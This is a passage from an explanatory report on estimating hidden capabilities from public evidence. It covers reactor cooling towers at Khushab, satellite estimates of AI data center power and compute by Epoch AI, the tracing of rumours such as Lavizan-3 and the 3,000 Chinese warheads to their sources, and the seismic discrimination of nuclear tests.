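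The first reactor had a row of eight cooling cells with fans, about 58 meters long and 10 meters wide, or 580 square meters. Cochran used a Russian estimate from the late 1950s that towers of this kind remove up to 0.093 to 0.116 MWt per square meter, which gives about 54 to 67 MWt for the whole row. He considered this consistent with a reactor in the 40 MWt class, because the Russian values might be too high for Khushab's hot summers.

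At the same rates, a 1,000 MWt reactor would need between about 8,600 and 10,800 square meters of towers, or 15 to 19 times the area at the first reactor. Cochran thought a reactor of that power would need a different kind of cooling, and he did not expect Pakistan to build so many cells. His example was two round towers, each 30 meters across, of the kind that served a power station in Washington State. Those two towers would cover about 1,400 square meters, so on Cochran's figures they would remove six to eight times as much heat per square meter as the Khushab towers. An analyst therefore has to know the type of tower to estimate a reactor's power from the tower area.

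The new site had no cooling system when Cochran wrote. He predicted that building one, perhaps within a year or two, would resolve any remaining doubt. If Pakistan built 8 to 16 cells of about 70 square meters each, that would be strong evidence for a power of 50 to 100 MWt. The test was fair because it could also have supported the institute's estimate. Two giant towers, or a row of cells more than a kilometer long, would have been very hard to reconcile with a small reactor.

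The towers Pakistan built were modest in size. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (2010), a group of independent experts, observed that the second reactor's towers resembled those of the first, which suggested a similar power. *Combining Satellite Imagery and 3D Drawing Tools for Nonproliferation Analysis* (Patton, 2012) used three-dimensional models of the towers, built from satellite images, to check whether their horizontal area was a sound basis for estimating power. It estimated 40 to 90 MWt for each of the three reactors then complete.

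Patton used the area to set an upper bound on plutonium production. A reactor cannot run for long at a higher power than its cooling system can handle, but its owner may build more cooling than it needs, as a reserve or for the hottest days. The towers were therefore strong evidence against a power of 1,000 MWt, but analysts could not use them to tell 50 MWt from 100 MWt.

Analysts still disagree within that narrower range. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Pakistan begins operating third Khushab plutonium production reactor* (2014) puts each of the first three reactors at 40 to 50 MWt. Albright, also using the towers, puts the second and third at 80 to 120 MWt and thinks the fourth may be more powerful still. In Defense News' *Fourth Pakistani Reactor Meets Long Term Goal* (2015), the Pakistani analyst Mansoor Ahmed argued that satellite images may not reveal an increase in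 a reactor's power and that conclusions from extra cooling towers are speculative. His objection casts some doubt on a claim that one reactor is twice as powerful as another, but much less on the conclusion that none of them is twenty times as powerful. Pakistan has never published the power of any of the four, so the estimates still can't be checked against official figures.

### The institute's later figures

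The institute lowered its estimate in stages. In June 2007, when it revealed the third reactor, it wrote that the second could be "as large as several hundred megawatts thermal" (Albright and Brannan, 2007, *Expansion of Pakistan's Nuclear Program*). The summary did not mention the earlier figure of 1,000 megawatts. *Update on Khushab Plutonium Production Reactor Construction Projects in Pakistan* (Albright and Brannan, 2009) gave no power for either reactor but still called the round object visible in the third a reactor vessel.

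Albright admitted the overestimate most clearly in October 2015, nine years after the original claim, when he wrote that the power of the newer reactors was "not as great as originally predicted". He expected all four reactors at Khushab together to make about 70 kilograms of plutonium a year. The 2006 report's estimate was more than 200 kilograms a year from the second reactor alone.

This was a correction rather than a retraction. Albright still interpreted the ring as a vessel, and he defended the 2006 figure as a judgment of the reactor's "ultimate capability", not of the power that Pakistan would actually achieve. The defense has some basis, because the original report described what the reactor was capable of, and the August reply allowed that Pakistan might run it below its maximum. But the estimates of 200 kilograms and 40 to 50 bombs were based on the reactor running at full power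 for most of the year. Pakistan also could not reach 1,000 MWt without adding a great deal of cooling equipment, which would be visible to satellites.

The correction to the 2006 claim is easy to miss because it is deep inside a long report on Pakistan's whole stockpile. The institute handled the supposed tritium plant at the same site much better, because Burkhard and colleagues announced the change of view in their first paragraph.

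The overstatement also drew attention away from a correct and important discovery. Cochran agreed the new reactor would at least double the rate at which Pakistan could make weapons containing plutonium. He even thought the institute had assumed too much plutonium per weapon. Pakistan might need only 2 to 3 kilograms for each if it surrounded a small plutonium core with highly enriched uranium, as American designers had learned to do in the 1940s. An estimate of bombs per year therefore depends on a guess about weapon design that analysts can't check from images of a reactor. Warhead counts often rest on several such guesses, as the figure of 3,000 for China did.

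### Cooling equipment at data centers

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so an outsider can estimate a data center's power from its cooling equipment, much as Cochran did for a reactor. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, does this for a public database of large AI data centers. It estimates that the database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent.

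Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch counts the cooling units in satellite images and estimates the capacity of each one from the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it covers, using relationships it derived from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. When it converts cooling capacity to IT power, it allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. It then multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others to get the power of the whole facility, unless it has better information about the site.

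Epoch's model can be checked against a permit document for a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, from which the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The permit gives the capacity as a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. An industry rule of thumb equates 3 gallons per minute with one "ton" of cooling, or 4,396 watts, so the permit's figure converts to about 211.7 megawatts, within 1 percent of the model's estimate.

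The match is good evidence that Epoch can estimate the capacity of cooling towers from above. It doesn't test whether Epoch can then estimate the power of the computers from that capacity. Google may have installed spare towers, or may not have filled the building with chips.

According to Epoch, product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice its model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. In practice the errors have been smaller. When Epoch had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's result was between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Epoch also calculates that 80 percent of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

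The range of 77 to 118 percent probably makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is. Epoch acknowledges that its largest errors were originally bigger and that it adjusted the model using the same reference figures. A model usually fits the cases used to adjust it better than it fits new ones. Several of the reference figures were also estimates, so agreement with them is weaker evidence than agreement with figures from a permit or a meter.

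Epoch made a much larger error at Fairwater, a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin. It mistook banks of fans for evaporative cooling towers and calculated the site's power as 1.5 gigawatts, but later learned that they were air-cooled condensers. Evaporative towers remove heat by evaporating some of their water, while air-cooled units blow air over sealed pipes, like a car radiator, and remove much less heat for their size. Both can look like rows of fans from directly above, but a side view helps distinguish them because evaporative towers are usually deeper.

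The institute seems to have made the same kind of mistake at Khushab. In both cases the analysts measured an object reasonably well but misidentified it. Epoch's factor of two does not cover this kind of mistake, because it describes the uncertainty in the capacity of a known type of equipment. Error ranges rarely include the chance that the analyst has misidentified what was measured.

Epoch could see that 1.5 gigawatts was far too high for a building the size of Fairwater's. Building size is a better check on power estimates for data centers than for reactors, because computers are spread across a data center's floor, while most of a reactor's building holds other things. It is still a rough check, since newer computers draw more power in the same space.

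Some data centers have little visible cooling equipment. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one of them can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch's cooling model does not cover these buildings. An analyst who took the lack of visible fans as a sign of low power would badly underestimate them. However, Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

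Epoch therefore prefers to combine sources. For Oracle and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it had six estimates of each building's power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. Some came from direct reports and others from its models of cooling and chips, and it settled on 147 megawatts. Air quality permits, which list backup diesel generators, also help, but operators of the largest sites increasingly install far less backup power than the computers need at their peak. The institute had no comparable records for Khushab because Pakistan does not publish permits for its military reactors.

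### From power to computing capacity

Even an accurate power figure does not determine how much computing a data center can do. Epoch estimates the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the surrounding servers and networks. It then multiplies that number by each chip's peak speed and expresses the result in H100-equivalents.

The calculation requires the type of chip. When a company has not disclosed it, Epoch infers it from estimates of which chips the company owns, assuming that chips go into use about three months after they are sold. Chips differ widely in how much computing they do per watt, so the error from misidentifying the chip can be larger than the error in the power figure.

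According to Epoch AI's public revision log, *AI data centers updates*, Epoch raised its estimate of the capacity of a Huawei data center in Wuhu, China, from 76,000 to 97,000 H100-equivalents on November 1, 2026, because more of the site had come into use. On November 6, it cut the estimate to 53,000. Its power estimate had hardly changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts.

Epoch had changed its assumption about the mix of chips. It had previously assumed about 100,700 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. It now assumed only 22,800 of these, along with two other kinds of Huawei chip and 83,600 H20s, which Nvidia had slowed down to sell in China under American export rules. The estimated number of chips rose from about 101,000 to 173,000, while the estimated computing capacity fell by 45 percent. A chip count alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that capacity had risen.

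In the same log, Epoch estimated on October 31 that Lake Mariner, a data center that Anthropic uses, had 210 megawatts of power and a computing capacity of 293,000 H100-equivalents, using Google's newest type of AI chip. That is only 7 percent more power than Wuhu, but more than five times the computing capacity. An outsider who knew a site's exact power but nothing about its chips could not tell which of the two computing capacities was closer to the site's own.

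H100-equivalents also measure peak speed, so they correspond to a reactor's maximum power, not the plutonium it has made. Albright assumes that the Khushab reactors achieve only 40 to 50 percent of their full output. Data centers also have idle chips and interruptions, and the work they complete depends on how long and how efficiently they run.

### The gigawatt claim for Colossus 2

Estimates based on cooling can also test a company's claims about itself. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, a data center his company xAI owns in Memphis, Tennessee, had started up as the first gigawatt-scale cluster for training AI. He said its power would rise to 1.5 gigawatts by April, according to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*.

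Epoch disputed this on January 19. In a post that appears in 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), it wrote that the site was running but lacked the cooling to operate 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. Winter matters because air-cooled equipment removes more heat when the air is cold. A Tom's Hardware article of the same title gave the cooling capacity as 350 megawatts. Epoch expected the site to reach a gigawatt in May.

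xAI does not appear to have answered Epoch's analysis publicly. But SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February, later published figures for the site in the filing that companies must make before they sell shares to the public. The filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 processors with roughly 210 megawatts of "compute power". In Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, Epoch takes this to mean the power of the AI servers and dates the cluster to October 2025. Adding 14 percent for networks and other equipment gives an IT power of 239 megawatts, which is also Epoch's figure for January 13, 2026, a few days before the announcement.

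Musk's figure was therefore about four times too high for the computers then running. Even with cooling and other overheads included at the highest ratio Epoch normally uses, the site would have drawn only about 335 megawatts. The announcement described a cluster already in operation, though Musk may have meant the capacity that xAI planned or had ordered.

Cooling capacity gave an upper bound on power here, as it had at Khushab. By Epoch's figure, the site had 350 megawatts of cooling for 239 megawatts of computers, probably in part because xAI had already installed equipment for the next chips. An analyst who took the cooling figure as the site's IT power would have overstated that power by almost half.

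The site then grew quickly. Epoch estimates that its IT power was 490 megawatts in early April, when Musk had promised 1.5 gigawatts, and 946 megawatts in mid-June. Including cooling, total power must have passed a gigawatt by then, so Epoch's forecast of May was off by a few weeks at most. Epoch now expects IT power to reach 1.5 gigawatts in early 2027.

The June figure depends partly on the company's own account. In the filing, the company promised an expansion of more than 220,000 processors and 400 megawatts, and Epoch checked whether the site had enough cooling and electricity for it. The cooling equipment seemed able to support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the power supply about 900. Both are a little below the 946 megawatts that Epoch published, but well within its usual margin of error. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so it deserves more trust than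 a post on social media. A developer that wanted to conceal a training run would leave its computers out of public filings where it could, and outsiders would have to estimate capacity from the cooling equipment and a guess about the chips.

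## Tracing a claim to its first source

Many claims about hidden sites begin with something a person said or wrote, and most readers see them only after others have repeated them. To trace such a claim, an analyst finds out where each author got the information, and then where that source got it. The analyst succeeds on reaching someone who could have known, such as an engineer who worked at the site or an official who saw its records. Krüger made calls about the Syrian textile mill and reached the man who had built it. Other searches end with a person who was guessing, or whom nobody can identify.

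Tracing also shows how many separate sources a claim has. Suppose a newspaper is three times as likely to report a secret plant if the plant exists as if it doesn't. If three newspapers investigated separately and all reported the plant, the odds that it exists would rise 27-fold. If two of them had copied the first, the odds would rise only threefold. Copying is easy to miss, because authors often don't say where they found a number. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) warns that reports on China's arsenal build on one another's estimates, sometimes without readers knowing.

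### An alleged enrichment site in Tehran

On February 24, 2015, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the exile group that had drawn attention to Natanz, held a press conference in Washington about a site it called Lavizan-3. According to AFP's *Iran opposition unveils secret Tehran nuclear site* (2015), Alireza Jafarzadeh, the group's deputy director, said Iran was doing research and development with advanced centrifuges inside a military base in Tehran's northeastern suburbs. He showed satellite images from Google Maps, which he said backed up information from "highly placed sources". The group said the site violated Iran's ongoing talks with foreign powers over its nuclear program.

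Other outlets added details, all of which came from the exile group. The Washington Times (2015) reported the group's claim that the work had gone on since 2008 with two advanced centrifuge models, the IR-2m and IR-4. The Tower, relaying a *Washington Post* story, described tunnels that supposedly led from under a building where Iran processed passports and identity cards. The newspapers could not verify the claims, and US officials declined to comment.

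Phillip Baxter, then a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, noticed that someone had already used the group's claims to label the site on Wikimapia, a map that anyone can edit. An analyst who looked the place up a month later could have mistaken the label for separate evidence.

Baxter (2015), in *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story*, compared the allegation with satellite images. In his strongest test, he looked for signs of excavation and found that the ground where the underground halls were supposed to be had not changed since 2004. Digging large halls produces a lot of earth however many centrifuges they are meant to hold, so this test applied to a laboratory as well as a full plant. It would have missed halls that Iran dug before 2004 and equipped later.

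Baxter's check of the power supply gave much weaker evidence against what the group had actually alleged. Natanz has a massive switching station, while he found no substation or high-voltage line at Lavizan-3. That is good evidence against a large enrichment plant. But a research laboratory with a modest number of centrifuges might run on an ordinary city supply, and a government can bury a power line, as Iraq did.

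Baxter also looked for a way to move uranium in and out. He saw no tunnel entrance for trucks, though he allowed that an experimental facility would have less need of one. He saw no motor vehicles on the grounds in more than a dozen images from ten years, but this proves little. If a truck were there 5 percent of the time, twelve images taken at random moments would all miss it about 54 percent of the time. A passport office should have vehicles outside too, so their absence hardly favors Iran's explanation over the exiles'.

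Baxter also looked for melted snow, which was a somewhat better test. People and machines underground need fresh air, and the warm air that comes out should melt snow around the vents. He found no bare patches in winter images. He considered whether the air might leave through the buildings instead, but they looked too small to vent enough of it. Again, the test depends on the size of the facility, since a small laboratory would need less air than a plant.

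The last test concerned a photograph of a heavy vault door, which the group said had a lead lining to stop radiation. Baxter pointed out that uranium gives off alpha particles, which a couple of sheets of paper can stop, so an enrichment plant does not need lead. His point removes one reason to believe the group, but it is not a reason to disbelieve it, because Iran might want a thick door on an enrichment hall to protect against bombs or thieves.

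The origin of the photograph was also disputed. An anonymous online article accused the group of taking it from the website of Ganjineh Mehr Pars, an Iranian company that made such doors. The group denied this in a statement, *Iran regime's hysteric reaction to NCRI* (2015). The group said that the company had built the doors for Lavizan-3, that the group's sources in Iran had supplied the picture, and that the company had only recently put the same picture online as a product sample. An old copy of the company's website could have shown whether the picture was there before the group began its investigation.

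But the group's defense, even if it was true, weakened the photograph as evidence. Baxter had understood that the group's pictures came from inside the tunnel. The group now said that someone had photographed the door at the company's workshop before delivery, and that the company had made vault doors for Natanz and sold others to Iranian ministries. The picture therefore showed that the company could make a heavy door, but only the group's unnamed sources connected the door to Lavizan-3.

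The statement also made the excavation test more informative, because work on the scale it described should have left some mark on the surface. The group described four underground halls and doors 40 centimeters thick. It said cranes had lowered the doors down an elevator shaft, along with a pickup truck to pull them into place.

Lewis and Krüger, who had both worked on the Syrian case, then found a person who had visited the site recently. Lewis wrote on his blog, in introducing Baxter's analysis, that the site was exactly what Iran said it was, a facility that made identification documents. The visitor's account was the only evidence from someone who had been inside. It was strong evidence that the document business was real, but weaker evidence about what lay underneath, because a visitor sees only what the hosts choose to show. Lewis did not name the visitor, so readers had to trust his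 judgment of the person, much as they had to trust the exiles about their sources.

Lewis later wrote a full report on the case for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit. He concluded that the site "probably does not house a secret centrifuge facility", which fits the evidence well. *A Nuclear Detective Story*, NTI's own announcement of the report, drops the "probably" and describes the allegation as "disproven". It also dates the allegation to 2014 instead of 2015.

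The group's success at Natanz gave journalists a reason to listen in 2015, and the group still cites it. When the group accused Iran of hiding another weapons site in 2025, Jafarzadeh said the information came from the same network that had exposed Natanz, according to PJ Media's *Is the Iranian Government Hiding a Nuclear Weapon Site* (2025). One success, even a partial one like Natanz, is a good reason to check the next claim, but it doesn't show how often the group is right, because a group that names enough suspicious places will sometimes name a real one.

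Part of the credit for Natanz may also belong to someone else. The Carnegie Endowment (2013), discussing an earlier allegation about an underground site, thought the exiles might be getting information from people connected to foreign intelligence agencies. If so, the quality of each claim depends on who supplied it and why, and a reporter who takes an allegation from the group to an intelligence official and hears the same story may have found its origin rather than a second source.

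### The 3,000 Chinese warheads

Karber's study of China's tunnels began with a different rumor. After the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, the chairman of a US defense panel had seen reports that a nuclear weapon might have exploded there, and Karber asked his Georgetown students to investigate. They concluded that none had, but they came across Chinese documentaries about missile tunnels. In December 2009, China announced that it had built 5,000 kilometers (about 3,000 miles) of these tunnels since 1985.

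Karber explained why he connected the tunnels to the number of warheads in an NPR interview, which appears in WHQR's *Team Ignites Debate Over China's Nuclear Tunnels* (2011). Chinese military writings mentioned a safe distance of about a mile between missiles in a tunnel. Because China had 3,000 miles of tunnel, he said, that spacing raised the question of whether it had more weapons than outsiders believed. He insisted that he did not know how many it had.

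Reaching 3,000 warheads this way requires assuming that China keeps missiles along the whole length of the tunnels, at the closest safe spacing, and that each missile has a nuclear warhead. Karber's own description of the tunnels makes this unlikely. He said that missiles could move through them and come out at different exits, which requires much of the tunnel to be empty. He also said that China's missile force had many conventional weapons. Zhang's *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"* instead explains the tunnels as protection for a few hundred weapons against a first strike. A country with a small arsenal has more reason to hide it than a country with thousands of warheads.

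At a seminar in September 2011, Karber also showed a slide with a more specific figure, 2,350 warheads, which he attributed to Chinese sources. Gregory Kulacki, who worked on East Asia at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, looked up the sources. He reported in *Research in the Internet Age* (2011) that they were personal blog posts by people who had come across a rumor and wondered whether it was true.

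Lewis recognized the rumor. Yang Zheng, a student in Singapore, had given the same figure in an online essay in 1996, and Lewis had rebutted it in 2004 and 2009 (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). He and Kulacki now traced it further back, as Lewis recounts in *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011).

Yang's essay was a copy of a 1995 message on Usenet, an early network of internet discussion groups. The writer posted under a Chinese version of the name Mark Twain and stayed anonymous so that his boss would not know he was wasting time. He had no inside information. He was replying to a mathematics professor's summary of an article in the Hong Kong magazine *The Trend*, and he made up a list of Chinese nuclear plants to go with it.

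Kulacki traveled to Hong Kong and searched the back issues until he found the September 1995 article. Its author used the pseudonym "Counter Left". The article claimed that China had six Xia-class missile submarines and had conducted undetected nuclear tests in Sichuan, which was enough to convince Lewis that it was unreliable.

One of the bloggers on Karber's slide had quoted a 1986 article by Bradley Hahn, a US naval officer, in the British journal *Navy International*. Kulacki (2011), in *The Sources of Karber's Sources*, compared it with the Hong Kong article in *The Trend*. Hahn had divided China's arsenal into 44 percent bombs, 34 percent strategic missiles, 20 percent tactical missiles and 2 percent mines. The corresponding shares in *The Trend* were 40, 34, 25 and 1 percent. Both articles also listed 250 nuclear-capable Qiang-5 aircraft.

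A sister magazine from the same office had published its own count of Chinese warheads two weeks before *The Trend*. That count ended at 1,245 warheads in 1985, although the magazine published it in 1995. Hahn's count ended at about 1,230 in 1986. A writer with access to Chinese records would have had no obvious reason to leave out the last ten years. The earlier figures match less well, since the magazine listed about 50 warheads for 1970 and Hahn listed 200. Kulacki suggested copying from Hahn as one possible explanation. It is the most likely one, but the Hong Kong writers may also have used something else.

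If Kulacki was right, an American's estimates had passed through Hong Kong, Usenet, Singapore and the Chinese internet before returning to Washington as Chinese evidence. Karber's students could have found this out, because the blogger who named Hahn was on their list of sources.

Karber had defended the figure in an email, saying it reportedly came from a leaked Chinese military document. Lewis wrote that the article in *The Trend* mentions no such document and that the mathematics professor had made a mistake, but Kulacki wrote that the article's authors did claim to have one. Either way, Karber had not seen any such document, or even the article. When he revised the slide in December, he labeled the figure "PRC '95 data" and cited another blog post. *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue* (Kulacki 2011) reports that the first sentence of that post gave *The Trend* as the source.

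He also argued that the number was widespread in China, pointing out on NPR that it appeared in the online encyclopedia Baidu. But independent estimates of a secret arsenal would be unlikely to agree on exactly 2,350, so the fact that this number appears in many places suggests copying. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking the DF Express*, a researchers' guide to Chinese sources, notes that private video makers in China typically have no privileged access to military information and often exaggerate for profit. Even posts on official military accounts need care, because the junior staff who probably run them sometimes improvise.

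Karber had better arguments than these. Others had also made high estimates in the 1990s, including the Russian general staff, which he said had published a figure of 2,000. He also objected that the low estimates assumed China had made no new material for weapons since 1991 and had not diverted any plutonium from civilian reactors. Outsiders could not completely rule out either possibility. His other example, an underground reactor complex that China had kept secret for decades, helped his case less because, by his own account, it had sat unused and so had produced no plutonium for warheads.

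China's stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium provide a check that doesn't depend on any of these articles. Kristensen calculated in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons* that 3,000 modern warheads would need 9 to 12 tons of plutonium and 45 to 75 tons of highly enriched uranium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated that China had about 1.8 tons of plutonium and 16 tons of highly enriched uranium. To reach even the lower plutonium figure, China would have had to make another 7 tons in secret, about four times as much as it was thought to have. Kristensen himself estimated that China had 240 warheads.

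That check was not exact. In 2023 the same panel estimated that China had about 2.9 tons of plutonium for weapons. According to the Pentagon, China had produced no large quantities since the early 1990s, so the 2011 figure may have been much too low. But even 2.9 tons is less than a third of what 3,000 warheads would require.

Kristensen also examined a valley near Kunming that the students had identified as a base for DF-31 missiles, apparently based on a post on a Chinese military forum. He placed an image of a DF-31 launcher over the satellite image at the same scale and found the roads and tunnel entrances too narrow for it. The students had the same satellite image but had not checked whether the launcher would fit. Kristensen thought the buildings looked like an ammunition depot.

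Kristensen's *STRATCOM Commander Rejects High Estimates for Chinese Nuclear Arsenal* reports that in August 2012 General Kehler, the head of US Strategic Command, rejected the high numbers and put the arsenal at "several hundred" warheads. Kehler had access to classified intelligence, so he was much better placed to know than any blogger. He released no evidence, but an American commander had little obvious reason to understate China's arsenal.

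China's arsenal has grown a great deal since then. The Pentagon estimated it at in the low 200s of warheads in 2020 and in the low 600s through 2024, and expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues now estimate about 620. This growth does not support Karber's figure of 3,000, since the total is still only about a fifth of that, and *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) dates most of the increase to after 2019.

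The figure of 620 also has fewer independent sources than it seems to. Choi (2026) attributed it to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in the *South China Morning Post* article *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*. But SIPRI explains in a footnote that its tables summarize work its authors publish in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in the same series as Kristensen and colleagues' estimate. The newspaper, SIPRI's yearbook and the *Bulletin* therefore all report the same estimate.

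That estimate is not fully independent of the Pentagon's either. Kristensen and colleagues write that they cannot reproduce the Pentagon's number from the forces they can observe unless they assign up to 160 warheads to China's new missile silos. Without those warheads, their total would be about 460. The Pentagon may well be right, but the close agreement between the two figures only weakly confirms either.

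Some analysts think even the official figures are too low. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes General Anthony Cotton, a later head of Strategic Command, as saying in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made". This is not quite true, because in 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected 818 Chinese warheads by 1994, more than China is thought to have now. Official estimates have been both too high and too low, so an analyst can't correct them by always adjusting in the same direction.

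### What data center operators announce

Analysts can often trace a claim about a data center to the company that built it. Unlike the Usenet writer, the company knows the facts, but it also has an interest in what other people believe.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares one company's statements with images of the site. In October 2024, Khazna Data Centers, a large builder in the Middle East, announced that it had broken ground on a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with 20 planned halls of 5 megawatts each. A free satellite image from the day before the announcement showed the outline of the site and freshly disturbed ground, so the claim that work had begun was accurate.

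On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the building's "steel structures" were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations and bare ground on the eastern side. A very fast crew might have put up the steel in the 18 days between, but in images from May 28 and June 10, builders still appeared to be laying concrete over the foundations. The metal frame first looked close to complete in an image from August 22, and part of the eastern end still had none.

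The federation cautions that Khazna may have used "steel structures" to mean something other than the thin metal supports visible in the images. The images are therefore strong evidence that the building's frame was not standing in April, but weaker evidence that the company's statement was false. To settle the matter, an analyst would have to ask Khazna what the phrase covered.

The company's schedule had slipped too. In October 2024 it promised the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. By April it expected to finish the "initial project phase" in December 2026. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months to complete, so the federation found the later date much more realistic. It suggested that companies may focus more on marketing at the start of a project and revise their dates as work proceeds.

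Khazna had a reason to make the project look further along than it was. Outsiders would expect a company that wanted to hide computing capacity to leave things out of its statements instead. Something like this happened with the power supply at Colossus, xAI's older data center in Memphis. The company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones.

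Those photographs came from a flight for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group with an interest in the matter. That interest mattered less than the exile group's did at Lavizan-3, because anyone could count the turbines in the photographs, while the picture of the vault door didn't show where Iran had installed it.

Separate publications about data centers can also share an origin. The federation's study repeats an Epoch AI estimate that Colossus uses roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, and the study's author had helped Epoch analyze satellite images for the same project. The author discloses this, but a reader who saw the range in both places might still mistake it for two separate estimates. Memphis's public utility was a more independent source, because it had its own records of the electricity it supplied. In May 2025 it announced that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts and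 had asked for another 150. Those figures covered only grid power, not whatever the turbines were generating.

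## Reading tremors and radiation as signs of a nuclear test

Outsiders can check a claim about a nuclear test more easily than a claim about a building. An underground explosion shakes the ground hundreds of kilometers away, and instruments belonging to several countries and universities record the shaking. Anyone who can get the records can repeat the analysis.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which countries began signing in 1996, bans nuclear explosions of any size. It is not in force because some countries that must ratify it have not done so. But its monitoring organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide network of instruments that detect ground tremors, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and traces of radioactive material.

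### How an explosion differs from an earthquake

Explosions and earthquakes both send two main kinds of wave through the ground. P waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel, arrive before S waves, which shake it from side to side. The delay between them grows with distance, so analysts can locate an event using arrival times at several stations. A tremor far from anywhere a government could have dug or drilled is almost certainly natural.

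Depth can settle the question too. Most underground nuclear tests took place less than 1.5 kilometers down and the deepest at about 4 kilometers, according to *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* (1997), by the Columbia University seismologist Sykes. A tremor that starts 20 kilometers down is therefore an earthquake. But analysts usually need a seismic station close to the event to measure its depth, because from far away a deep event looks much like a shallow one that happened a moment earlier.

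If an event is shallow and near a test site, analysts compare its P and S waves. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, which produces strong P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces relatively strong S waves. A high ratio of P to S therefore suggests an explosion. The rock the waves travel through also changes them, so analysts need records of known explosions and earthquakes in the same area, preferably from the same station.

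All of this is harder for small events. Each one-unit drop in magnitude means waves a tenth as large, so only a few stations may record a small event. The P/S ratio separates explosions from earthquakes best at high frequencies, which fade with distance. Averaging the stations' readings also tends to overstate a small event's magnitude because, as Sykes explains, the stations that still detect it are mostly those where the local geology makes signals unusually strong.

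Seismic waves also can't show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical, but radioactive gas can. Splitting uranium or plutonium atoms produces several radioactive forms of xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything and can leak out through cracks in the rock. Reactors release these forms too, so analysts tell a test from a reactor by their proportions, which change over time because each form decays at a different speed. Analysts also use weather records to trace the air back to where it came from.

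Failing to detect xenon is only weak evidence that no nuclear test took place. De Geer (2012) notes in *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010* that xenon confirmed North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, which yielded about 0.9 kilotons (equivalent to 900 tons of TNT). No station detected xenon from the second test in 2009, although it was about five times as powerful.

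### An earthquake under the Kara Sea

On August 16, 1997, seismic stations recorded a small event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons until 1990. CIA analysts first told senior US officials that it was a nuclear explosion, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. On August 28, the *Washington Times* reported that officials suspected a secret Russian test with a yield of 100 to 1,000 tons.

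Sykes examined the reasons officials had given the newspaper. One was that monitoring equipment put the event at a depth of zero, which did not fit an earthquake under the sea. But no station was close enough to measure the depth, so seismologists had set it to zero to calculate the location, as they often do. The yield was also doubtful. The monitoring network's magnitude of 3.9 was an uncorrected average from two stations. Sykes corrected it to 3.25, which would mean a yield of about 50 tons if the event had been an underground nuclear explosion.

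The officials also had satellite images of unusual activity at the test site. Russia said it was conducting or preparing experiments that the treaty allows, in which chemical explosives blow apart nuclear material without starting a chain reaction. Sykes counted five small earthquakes near the islands in eleven years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any three months is about 11 percent, so an earthquake during such work was not a great coincidence.

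The location was the strongest evidence against a test. The monitoring network's computers had placed the event offshore about an hour after it happened. On August 21, a week before the newspaper story, the Norwegian seismologist Frode Ringdal sent the Pentagon a fax that put it at sea, at least 100 kilometers from the test site. Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, noted that the water there is about 400 meters deep, so a test would have required a vast drilling operation or left signals in the water. They also found that at KEV, a station in northern Finland, the delay between P and S waves was about eight seconds longer than for a Soviet test in 1990, so the event must have been farther from the station than the test site is.

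The treaty network's nearest station, in northern Norway, was under repair after a power surge. Researchers used KEV, a station outside the network, because it was close by and had recorded earlier Soviet tests. Richards and Kim found that the event's P/S ratio at KEV was low, like an earthquake's.

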